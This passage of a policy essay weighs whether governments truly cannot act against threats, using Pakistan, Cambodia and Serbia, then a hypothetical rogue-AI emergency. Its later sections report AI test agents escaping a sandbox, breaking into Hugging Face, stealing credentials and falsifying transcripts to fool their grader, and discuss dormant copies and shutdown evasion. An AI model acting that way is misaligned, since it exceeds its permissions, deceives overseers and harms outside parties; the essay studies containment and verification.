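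Brookings' *Pakistan's Osama bin Laden Report* emphasizes the commission's statement about the ISI, Pakistan's main military intelligence service. The commission wrote that the service had at best shown incompetence that was "astonishing, if not unbelievable", and that at worst people in it whom the commission could not identify had been complicit.

A secluded fugitive might have stayed hidden in the house without official protection, although many outsiders thought its location proved that he had it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden in such a town for six years if officials protected him, and a 30 percent chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 3. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) that officials were protecting him would move to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. That is a good reason to investigate, but not enough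 to support an accusation.

The details of the household lower the ratio further. The commission described a family living in complete seclusion, hidden even from others in the compound, so it is less surprising that neighbors and police noticed nothing.

The house had irregularities that should have attracted officials' attention. For example, its owners never paid taxes, according to Carnegie Endowment (2013). If tax collectors had pursued everyone else on the street, their neglect of this house would have been suspicious. But the commission saw the failures as symptoms of a national malaise. Where officials neglect most of their duties, their neglect of one house is little evidence that they treated it differently because of who lived there.

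Pakistan's record against other militants in the area is just as ambiguous. Abu Faraj al-Libi, once al-Qaeda's third-ranking leader, had lived in Abbottabad, and shortly before the raid Pakistani officers arrested Umar Patek, an Indonesian militant, near bin Laden's home. Patek's arrest shows that the security services could find a foreign militant in the town. But officers hiding bin Laden there would have had good reason not to draw attention to the town with an arrest nearby. One part of the ISI could also have made the arrest without knowing what another part was doing.

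The raid itself was better evidence of incompetence. The commission found that Pakistan's security services had failed to detect the American intelligence operation in Abbottabad and did not react to the raid until it was over. These failures humiliated the army, so it is unlikely that anyone staged them. If the security services missed foreign agents and helicopters, they could also have missed bin Laden, who never went out.

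American officials searched the papers and computers they took from the house. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said that month that he had seen no evidence that Pakistan's top leaders had known, and some evidence that they had not. He still supposed that somebody in the country had known. His statement is more credible because Washington was furious with Pakistan at the time. But Washington also had a reason to avoid a complete break, because it needed Pakistani roads to supply its army in Afghanistan.

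Pakistan's later conduct did not settle whether it had been complicit either. It imprisoned Shakil Afridi, a doctor who had helped the CIA look for bin Laden, officially for links to a militant group. As far as is publicly known, it has tried no official for sheltering bin Laden. A state covering up its complicity might behave this way, but so might an embarrassed one, because few governments forgive a citizen for secretly working for a foreign intelligence service.

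The United States kept bin Laden's address secret before the raid, so Pakistan never had to decide whether to arrest him. That decision would have been the best test of its claim. Bapat and colleagues used Pakistan as their leading example of a state whose intentions outsiders cannot read, and outsiders still cannot read its intentions toward bin Laden.

The commission could not replace that test. An official Pakistani body's admission that the army and police were negligent is believable because it hurts the state. The commission's failure to find complicity is weaker evidence, because any complicit officers would have had the strongest motive and the best opportunity to destroy records.

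### Cambodia and the scam compounds

Scam compounds like those on Myanmar's border have flourished in Cambodia since the mid- to late 2010s. Criminal groups lure foreign workers there with false job offers, then hold them in with guards, walls and razor wire. In July 2026 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that such scams caused worldwide losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

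Cambodia said it had trouble finding people, but did not flatly say that it could not close the compounds. In a May 2025 letter, which Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) reprints, Cambodia's anti-trafficking committee said the authorities had received 3,553 requests for help from foreigners since the start of 2024. They had found the people in 1,762 cases and failed to find them in 335. The other 1,456 requests, or 41 percent, lacked identification for the sender, a specific address or contact details.

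This explanation was plausible, since guards often took or monitored the captives' telephones. But Amnesty had sent the committee a list of 53 compounds, and the letter contained no acknowledgement of it or response to it. A government that lacked addresses should have been interested in that list. The letter also showed that the authorities had made choices unrelated to missing information. They did not treat a plea for rescue as a complaint requiring a criminal investigation, and they often searched for the sender "with the cooperation of the premises' owner".

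Survivors said police would come to the gate of a compound, wait while a manager brought out the person who had asked for help, and leave without looking for anyone else. A Malaysian man said police visited his compound at least three times, talked to the managers and left. After each visit, he said, the managers took away and punished someone he believed had called for help. Another captive said police told him he had to stay because he had signed a contract.

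Amnesty found that abuse had continued at 20 of the 53 compounds after police or soldiers intervened, in one case at least four times. It saw no sign that the authorities had investigated another 18. They had taken some action at 13, but Amnesty could not tell whether the abuse continued there. Only two appeared to have closed because of state action. The method may exaggerate the failures somewhat, because once police close a compound for good, there are no new survivors to interview. But the compounds where abuse continued after an intervention outnumber those that the state appeared to have closed by ten to one, and survivors' accounts from different towns were very similar.

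The repeated visits are the most revealing part of the evidence. A police force might never reach a compound because it lacks vehicles or does not know the compound exists, but neither explanation fits a force that has been to the gate four times.

### A standard that allows for weakness

The United States judges other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year, under a law meant to distinguish governments that are unable to act from those that are unwilling. Title 22 of the US Code requires the secretary of state to consider how far officials have taken part in trafficking or condoned it. The secretary must also consider whether the government is devoting enough of its budget to the problem, and which measures are reasonable "in light of the resources and capabilities of the government", so a country should not fail merely because it is poor.

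Governments that neither meet the minimum standards nor make significant efforts to do so are placed in Tier 3, the lowest rank, which allows the president to withhold some kinds of aid. The law treats a government "policy or pattern" of trafficking as proof that the government is not making significant efforts.

The US State Department's *2022 Trafficking in Persons Report* moved Cambodia down to Tier 3 "even considering the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic" on its capacity. American officials had therefore considered weak capacity as an excuse and found it insufficient. A Cambodian official told VOD, a local news outlet, that the country had cooperated with Washington and was disappointed. The State Department's *2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* went further, describing complicity by senior officials and active interference with enforcement. In 2025 Cambodia became one of 13 countries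 with a documented policy or pattern of trafficking, according to Freedom Collaborative's *The delayed U.S. TIP Report names Cambodia as a state sponsor*.

The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* contains good evidence for both explanations. Cambodian police lacked vehicles, computers and forensic tools, and most had no training in basic investigative techniques. Police units paid for trafficking investigations out of their own funds and waited months for the government to reimburse them, sometimes only in part. So an officer in a border town who said he could not investigate a large compound may well have been telling the truth.

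Those shortages do not explain the rest of the findings. Local police sometimes needed permission from senior officials to enter a compound, and compounds often received warning of raids. Some reopened within days after their operators paid seven-figure "fines" to high-level officials. The government had never arrested or prosecuted a suspected owner or operator, including a senator under US sanctions. Yet Cambodia's joint task force with a foreign government against online sexual abuse had identified 210 child victims of sex trafficking, so its police could handle difficult computer crime cases when they had support and permission.

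Many of these allegations come from observers the State Department does not name, and Washington has diplomatic reasons to rank some governments leniently and others harshly. The finding about owners was easier to check, because Cambodia could have refuted it by naming an owner it had prosecuted.

### Chen Zhi and the crackdown

On July 4, 2025, Prime Minister Hun Manet ordered a national crackdown, threatening uncooperative officials with transfer or dismissal. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) reports that by late July the government was claiming raids at nearly 140 locations and more than 3,000 arrests. In its May letter, the anti-trafficking committee had counted only 28 locations since the beginning of 2024.

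Most of the increase in raids must have come from the order, because Cambodia had not trained a new police force between May and July. Its figures are unreliable, since an official report in December gave the number of raided locations as only 118. But even that lower number, reached in about five months, is more than four times what the police had managed in well over a year.

The pressure on Cambodia also grew that year. Fighting broke out on the border with Thailand, and ceasefires in October and December made removing scam compounds a condition for resuming joint management of the border. Police had long known about scam operations in the mountains of Kampot province but acted only after the death of a South Korean man attracted wide publicity.

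On October 14, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. They accused him of running compounds that used forced labor for cryptocurrency fraud. Chen, a Chinese-born Cambodian citizen, had been an adviser to the prime minister.

Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China in January 2026, less than three months after the indictment and less than four years after the 2022 downgrade. Later that month it arrested Ly Kuong, a tycoon whom the BBC had linked to several compounds. In April it arrested Li Xiong, a former chairman of the payment company Huione Pay, and handed him to China at Beijing's request. The police evidently had the means to detain even prominent suspects.

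Cambodia sent Chen to China rather than to the United States, which had indicted him, so his arrest is less informative about how far Cambodia was willing to go. Cambodia has close relations with China and no extradition treaty with the United States. A public trial in New York might also have revealed which Cambodian officials had helped him. Outsiders cannot tell whether that influenced the decision, but with Chen in China, Cambodian courts are unlikely to hear the evidence.

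The crackdown did expose real difficulties. In February 2026 police in one province admitted that a raid on a major compound had overwhelmed them. Amnesty cites public reporting that the country had only one shelter that accepted people from the compounds, with room for 100, while thousands were leaving. Closing a large compound full of captives takes far more people than arresting its owner, and Cambodia may have been unable to do it humanely without help.

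Other failures look more like protection. Amnesty found evidence of intervention by the authorities at only 24 of the 86 compounds it had identified by April 2026, though it accepted that they had probably visited others. At least four times, managers moved captives before a raid, probably after a warning from police. One captive described a car with military license plates leading his group across the country. In December and January, during the crackdown, the gambling regulator approved plans for at least 16 casinos directly linked to known compounds.

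In August 2026 the Cambodian government declared that it had eradicated large-scale scam operations. Mark Taylor, a trafficking consultant who had worked in Cambodia, told Associated Press that confidence in this claim was "severely misplaced", citing credible signs that large operations and recruitment continued. The Blue Dragon Children's Foundation, which rescues trafficked people from neighboring Vietnam, reported that calls for help had fallen drastically but not stopped. This evidence is valuable because it does not come from the Cambodian government. The fall could partly reflect tighter control of telephones, but it suggests that many compounds really had closed.

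The official totals are harder to use. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) noted in September that the government had not published a full list of the sites it had raided, so nobody could check its totals. In August the government had counted 58,266 foreigners rescued and deported since July 2025. In November, Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) reported an official figure of 23,760 repatriated over a longer period. The later total is less than half the earlier one, so the two are inconsistent unless they count different groups of people.

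Xinhua also reported 5,032 suspects in pretrial detention, up from 3,477 in August, and 18 revoked casino licenses. A government that was only pretending to act would be unlikely to go this far. But The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the compounds had been arrested. By late 2026 Cambodia had therefore become willing to close compounds and detain thousands of suspects, but remained largely unwilling to pursue its own elite.

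### How long the answers took

The three judgments took very different lengths of time.

| Question | Time to an answer | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Could Serbia find and arrest Mladić? | Nearly 16 years from his indictment | Serbia arrested him |
| Did Pakistani officials know where bin Laden was? | Still open more than 15 years after the raid | Nothing so far |
| Could Cambodia act against the compounds and their owners? | About three and a half years from the US downgrade | Mass raids and Chen Zhi's arrest |

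As in Myanmar and Greece, the faster a state changes its behavior, the stronger the evidence that it could have acted earlier. Cambodia went from occasional visits to mass raids in about two months, and Serbia caught Karadžić two weeks after its government changed. Serbia arrested Mladić almost three years after that change, so his arrest is much weaker evidence that it could have caught him in 2008.

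The prosecutor and the State Department both rejected the host government's account years before events proved them largely right. They repeatedly asked for specific things, such as an archive or the prosecution of an owner, and published the results. No outsider made such requests about Abbottabad, because the one government that knew the address could not risk asking about it.

These cases cannot show how often outsiders misjudge a host. They are well known partly because later events contradicted the host's account. A government that truthfully says it cannot find someone may never be able to prove it. In 2010 Mladić's family asked for a legal declaration that he was dead. If he had died in hiding, Serbia could have searched honestly for years and still looked as though it was protecting him.

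## Reaching a judgement within hours in an AI emergency

No government seems yet to have told another that it could not stop an out-of-control AI system on its territory. So any method for judging such a claim has to draw on other kinds of cases, such as Cambodia's scam compounds, and on what happened when AI agents broke into outside companies' computers in 2026.

Researchers have begun to write about how to respond when people lose control of an AI system, but most of their work focuses on what countries can do within their own borders. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response and recommended closer international coordination. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben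 and colleagues, 2025) offers policy makers tools for preparing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks containment measures by severity, from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty, but does not address geopolitics or how to verify that an incident is real. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could quickly cut the power to a rogue AI system, and covers only the United States.

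Suppose the warehouse outside the capital now houses an AI system whose operator has lost control of it. The system is attacking the hospitals, and the interior ministry again says it cannot stop the attack. These studies leave open how other governments could judge within hours whether the ministry is telling the truth.

One difference from the ransomware case favors the ministry. A gang that leaves local people alone does its host little harm, but a system that nobody controls may attack the host next. Fewer governments are likely to want to protect such a system, so the hospitals' government should probably start by treating unwillingness as less likely than it would with a gang. The host may still protect the system because it hopes to regain control of a valuable model, or because its own army built the system and wants to hide the fact.

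### How fast anyone traced the 2026 break-ins

The Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of how quickly an honest party can act. OpenAI was slow to act even though it owned the test environment, employed experts and had strong reasons to stop its agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the open internet on July 8, 2026, and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. In less than 13 hours, they went from one part of those systems to administrator access across several groups of machines. The alert that started OpenAI's response came on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine underneath their test environment.

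That alert concerned OpenAI's own computers. The company connected it with Hugging Face only the next day, and partly by accident. During its investigation, OpenAI found some stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) and asked Hugging Face to cancel them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible.

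If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could honestly have said it knew of no such attack. It contacted Hugging Face that day as a customer worried about its own data.

An outsider who later obtained OpenAI's internal records might have concluded that it was tolerating the agents. In late May, a team there had seen agents getting unauthorized internet access. After an alert on June 27, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications at the time. That explanation is self-interested, but the company gained nothing from letting its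 own systems come under attack, so confusion is more likely than tolerance. Anthropic also discovered three break-ins of its own, dating back as far as April, only when it reviewed its tests after the OpenAI incident, according to the office of US Representative Ted Lieu.

Finding every copy took OpenAI longest. By July 23 its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On July 29, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down another saved version in the company's own systems, although nobody had been hiding it from them.

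Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that Washington took three days to get an AI model switched off in June 2026, even though the developer was an American company. A requesting state should not expect a poorer government dealing with a less cooperative operator to act much faster. A slow answer to a hard question is therefore very weak evidence of bad faith.

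### Requests that work as tests

A demand to "stop the system" is too broad to test whether the host state is only pretending it cannot act, because perhaps nobody could stop it in an afternoon. The hospitals' government will learn more from a series of smaller requests, each with its own deadline.

The easiest request is that an official with authority answer the call. The next is that the host order the operator to preserve its logs, the records of what its machines did and when. The host can send a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the log files, without reading the logs or handing them over at this stage. If someone later altered the files, the hash would no longer match.

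Cutting the network or power to a named building is harder, though it takes only minutes if the operator agrees. If the operator refuses, even a rich state may struggle. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped system fast enough. Blocking every network path requires reaching many private companies, and missing one path may defeat the effort. Backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

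Admitting outside engineers takes longer, since they must travel or get remote access, and somebody has to decide what they may see. Finding every copy of the AI system is the hardest task. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut one down. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run one to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train one. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices.

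Outsiders can learn more from an easier request, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 80 percent of weak states that want to help would cut the power to a named building within two hours, but only 20 percent of states protecting the system would. Failure would then be four times as likely from a protecting state as from a willing one, a likelihood ratio of 4. If outsiders had considered the two equally likely beforehand, a failure would raise the probability of protection from 50 to 80 percent.

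Now suppose the hospitals' government asks the host to find every copy, which only 15 percent of willing states and 5 percent of protectors would manage. Failure is then about 1.12 times as likely for a protector as for a willing state (95/85), so it would raise the probability that the host is a protector from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

The same calculation works for the other requests, again with invented figures.

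| Request and deadline | Willing weak states that comply | Protectors that comply | Ratio if the host fails | Ratio if the host complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the call, one hour | 95% | 85% | 3.0 | 0.89 |
| Preserve the logs and send a hash, two hours | 85% | 55% | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| Cut off a named building, two hours | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Admit outside engineers, one day | 50% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.30 |
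| Find every copy, one week | 15% | 5% | 1.12 | 0.33 |

A host that found every copy would give good evidence of its sincerity. But if the host is initially as likely to be sincere as pretending, it would fail nine times out of ten, and the requesting state would have waited a week to learn almost nothing. The request to cut off the building provides useful evidence within two hours, whether or not the host complies.

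A request can also be too easy to reveal much. A protector loses nothing by answering the telephone, so a prompt answer is only weak evidence that a state is willing to act. The best request is easy for a willing state to grant but damaging for a protector. Cutting off the building fits because it interrupts the system that the protector wants to keep running.

The ratio of 4 depends on the host having a practical and lawful way to act. If only 30 percent of willing weak states could cut the power in two hours, and 20 percent of protectors would, the ratio for a failure would be 80/70, or about 1.14, and the test would be nearly as useless as asking for every copy. The findings of Colgan and colleagues suggest that 80 percent is much too high an estimate of the share of willing weak states that could act when the operator resists and the government has to find a legal power it has never used.

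The hospitals' government can raise that percentage by the way it asks. It should specify the result, such as taking the building offline by four o'clock, and let the host choose between the operator's switch, the network cables and the electricity supply. It can attach a draft of the emergency order and keep an engineer on the line. It should also prefer results it can check from outside, so it does not have to rely on another letter from the ministry.

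A host that is protecting the system could still cheat by moving it first and then cutting the power to an empty building, as managers in Cambodia moved captives before raids. A short deadline makes this harder. But the system might also have copied itself elsewhere without anyone's help. If the attacks continue after the warehouse loses power, the host has still done what it promised, and the hospitals' government must find out where the system is now running before it can accuse anyone.

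Sending requests to several bodies at once helps to show whether a state is divided and which body is obstructing. For example, the operator may offer to disconnect the machines but the ministry forbids it, or the ministry may give the order but the power company ignores it.

### What arrives in the first hour, day and week

The evidence that helped settle the earlier cases, such as arrests, sentences and defectors' stories, mostly takes months or years to appear. In an emergency, the requesting state has to rely on evidence that arrives sooner.

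| When | Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Reply to the call | Whether an official with authority is engaged | What that official intends |
| First hour | Network traffic | Whether the building is still sending attacks, and whether a promised disconnection took place | Where the system is really running |
| First day | Response to offered help | Whether the host will let others remove the obstacle it complains of | Why it refuses, if it gives no reason |
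| First day | Operator logs | Which accounts and machines the system used | Whether the system or the operator falsified them |
| First day | Power use | Whether the building is drawing electricity from the grid | What its computers are doing, or whether generators have taken over |
| First day to first week | Satellite heat images | Whether the building is still giving off heat | Which programs are running in it |
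| First week | Chip records | Who bought large numbers of AI chips, and so where else copies might run | Where the chips are now |

Network traffic is the fastest of these, and outsiders can watch some of it without the host's permission. But tracing it can lead to the wrong place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a program that somebody had left open on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for part of the attack. Anyone tracing the traffic back might have stopped at Modal, although the agents were running in OpenAI's test environment. If a host had been asked to cut off a building on the basis of that trace, doing so would have interrupted one route but left the agents running.

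Logs give much more detail but need more caution than in an ordinary investigation, because the AI system itself may have tampered with them. The evaluation group METR sent investigators to OpenAI after the July incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would grade their work. Colgan and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an agent feeds its operator false logs for weeks while it breaks into hospitals and utilities. The operator would sincerely tell its government that nothing was wrong, and the government would repeat this to the victims in good faith. False logs are therefore weak evidence against the host until somebody knows who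 falsified them.

Reading the logs also takes time, although AI has shortened the job. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review. It spent six days at OpenAI over two and a half weeks, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A first-day reading of the logs can help investigators decide where to look next, but it is a poor basis for an accusation.

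Power use and heat images can help check whether a promise to shut down a data center has been kept, but they can't show which programs are running, because a data center doing its customers' accounts looks much like one running a dangerous model. If the ministry says it has cut the power, the grid operator's figures should show a sudden drop. If the building stays hot through the next day, generators may have kept it running. The host may not have known about the generators, so the hospitals' government should ask about them before it concludes that the ministry lied. Cloud or a badly timed satellite pass can delay the heat image until it is too late to be useful.

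Chip records are nearly useless in the first hours but become valuable once the named building is offline and investigators need a list of other places to search. The records may miss chips that buyers resold or smuggled, and older machines that can still run a small model.

A state's response to an offer of help is usually the most informative evidence on the first day, provided the hospitals' government can tell an honest refusal from an evasive one.

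### Honest reasons to refuse

A host that could disconnect the building may decline openly and for a good reason, without protecting anything.

The host may doubt the claim. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which participants, including current and former American officials, faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. The organizers withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercises show how much attribution matters but not how hard it would be in practice. A foreign ministry that receives an urgent demand has even less information, and the demand may come from a rival government. The AI system could even send the demand itself, posing as that government to get somebody else's computers shut down.

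Early accounts also contain mistakes. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The weakness was in something one of Modal's customers had put there. A government that received a complaint about the "hacked" company could have checked, found no breach and truthfully said so.

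A government can answer a host's doubt by sending evidence the host can test for itself. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials, an account and a computer's name that appeared in both their investigations, and within a day settled what neither could have settled alone. The hospitals' government could send a similar list of stolen credentials, network addresses and times, and ask the warehouse's operator to look for matches. This would reveal little to a host that is protecting the attacking system, since that system already has what it stole. A host that refuses to make the comparison can no longer give doubt as its reason for not acting.

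Fear of spying is harder to remove. Engineers with access to the warehouse could copy government files, trade secrets or the AI model itself, and the host would be foolish to trust them just because people were in danger. But a state can help without sending anyone. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack on it with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own computers, so none of the attack data or credentials left them. A requesting state could offer such a tool, with instructions, to a host that will not admit its engineers. A host short of experts would have little reason to refuse, though it might want to inspect the software first.

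The most serious objection is that other people depend on the same machines. In the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, the rogue agent runs on rented capacity in a data center that houses many firms' computers. If a clinic keeps its records there, cutting the power could endanger the host country's patients to protect another country's. Even governments that accept the danger as real might disagree about whether that trade-off is justified.

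An honest host in this position can usually name the clinic and propose something narrower, such as disconnecting one row of machines now and the rest after moving the records. A protector will more often leave the objection vague. Suppose 60 percent of honest hosts and 15 percent of protectors would make a workable counteroffer within a few hours. A protector would then be about 2.1 times as likely as an honest host to make no counteroffer (a likelihood ratio of 85/40).

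The hospitals' government could combine these results on the first day. Few states would want to shelter a system that might turn on them, so suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the other state is pretending. If that state fails to cut off the building, the odds rise to even. If it also refuses help and makes no counteroffer, they rise to about 2.1 to 1, or 68 percent. A confused ministry might produce both failures, and the real figure would then be lower. By the thresholds in the earlier example, this is enough for a blunt private demand to the head of government but not for sanctions.

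### What governments can arrange beforehand

Preparation could remove most of the honest excuses that states have in the first hours. So far governments have prepared mainly at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, and that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. In July 2026, DW described a proposal in the United States to have companies disable or slow down the processes that a rogue system depends on. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert, and that it is working toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. These measures may make a host state better able to act,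 but a foreign government still needs to know whom to call there.

A contact point is an official, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who has authority to act on such a call. It costs little, and it makes silence stronger evidence that a state is only pretending it cannot act. Suppose that without a contact point, 50 percent of willing states and 60 percent of protectors would fail to give a useful reply in the first hour, because the message would be passed between ministries. A protector would then be only 1.2 times as likely as a willing state to be silent. If a contact point and regular test calls cut those figures to 5 and 30 percent, the ratio would rise to 6. Operators of large data centers also need contact points, since they control the fastest shutoff switches.

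Drills give governments a record of how quickly a state can act, so they have to guess less in an emergency. A host that took a building offline in 40 minutes during a drill in March cannot easily explain in June why the same act needs two days. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers train regularly on their procedures for raising the alarm, and governments could take part and time the results. However, a state that plans to plead inability later has a reason to perform badly. Outsiders can reduce that incentive by offering training after a poor drill and then repeating the drill. If the state accepts the training and never improves, they have a reason to investigate.

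Declared capacities are written statements of what a host can do and how fast, such as "we can disconnect any licensed data center within three hours". They would give outsiders realistic figures to replace the invented ones above. Some honest governments will not want to publish their weaknesses and may agree only to a confidential declaration to a few partners. An honest declaration can also be incomplete, because a government may not know which AI systems are running in its country. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack.

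Advance consent would help most in a crisis. A host could agree now that named engineers may enter on certain conditions, or that an operator may disconnect a system at a foreign partner's request without waiting for ministry approval. The requesting state would then not need to rely on the disputed "unwilling or unable" test. If the host withdrew its consent just as the emergency began, that would be strong evidence of unwillingness, unless the requesting state had broken the conditions.

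A treaty that lets outsiders disconnect a country's data centers is also the arrangement that honest governments are most likely to reject. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that foreign governments will hesitate to use American AI agents if the companies must keep a remote kill switch ready, and that such a rule would feed European fears that Washington could turn off American technology at will. The treaty would raise the same fear, so refusing to sign it is very weak evidence of how a state would behave in an emergency. Contact points and drills require much less trust, so a refusal of those is somewhat more suspicious, and governments should try them first.

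### First moves that are right either way

A requesting state can act before it reaches a judgement. Participants in the exercises described by Smith and colleagues looked for "no-regret" responses, which would be right whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

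In July, for example, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let an attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines, canceled credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, all before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Knowing whose they were would have changed whom the company called, but hardly any of the repairs.

The hospitals' government can do the equivalent by disconnecting its own compromised systems, restoring patient records from backups and cancelling every credential the attacker may hold. It can also ask the model's developer to shut down the copies of the model it controls, and ask network companies in third countries to block the attacks. None of this requires the host's cooperation. At the same time, it should ask the host to preserve the logs and take the building offline, and offer help with both. These requests are the quickest way to stop the harm if the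 ministry is sincere, and if it is protecting the system, they take an hour or two and produce the evidence the government will need next.

Public accusations, sanctions and remote break-ins should ordinarily wait, because they are hard to undo and could end the cooperation that an honest host would have given. Participants in the exercises similarly thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China as the attacker while also asking it to help lock down networks against a rogue AI system. But the wait has to be short. If more people in the hospitals will die with each hour of delay, a lower probability of bad faith is enough to justify stronger action.

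A measure that works whether the host state cannot act or is only pretending is not always the best one to take first. In a RAND paper from November 2025, Vermeer examined three ways the United States might act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area; a shutdown of the global internet; and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. None of them depends on the host state's answer, but the first two would cut off hospitals everywhere, including in countries whose governments had already agreed to help.
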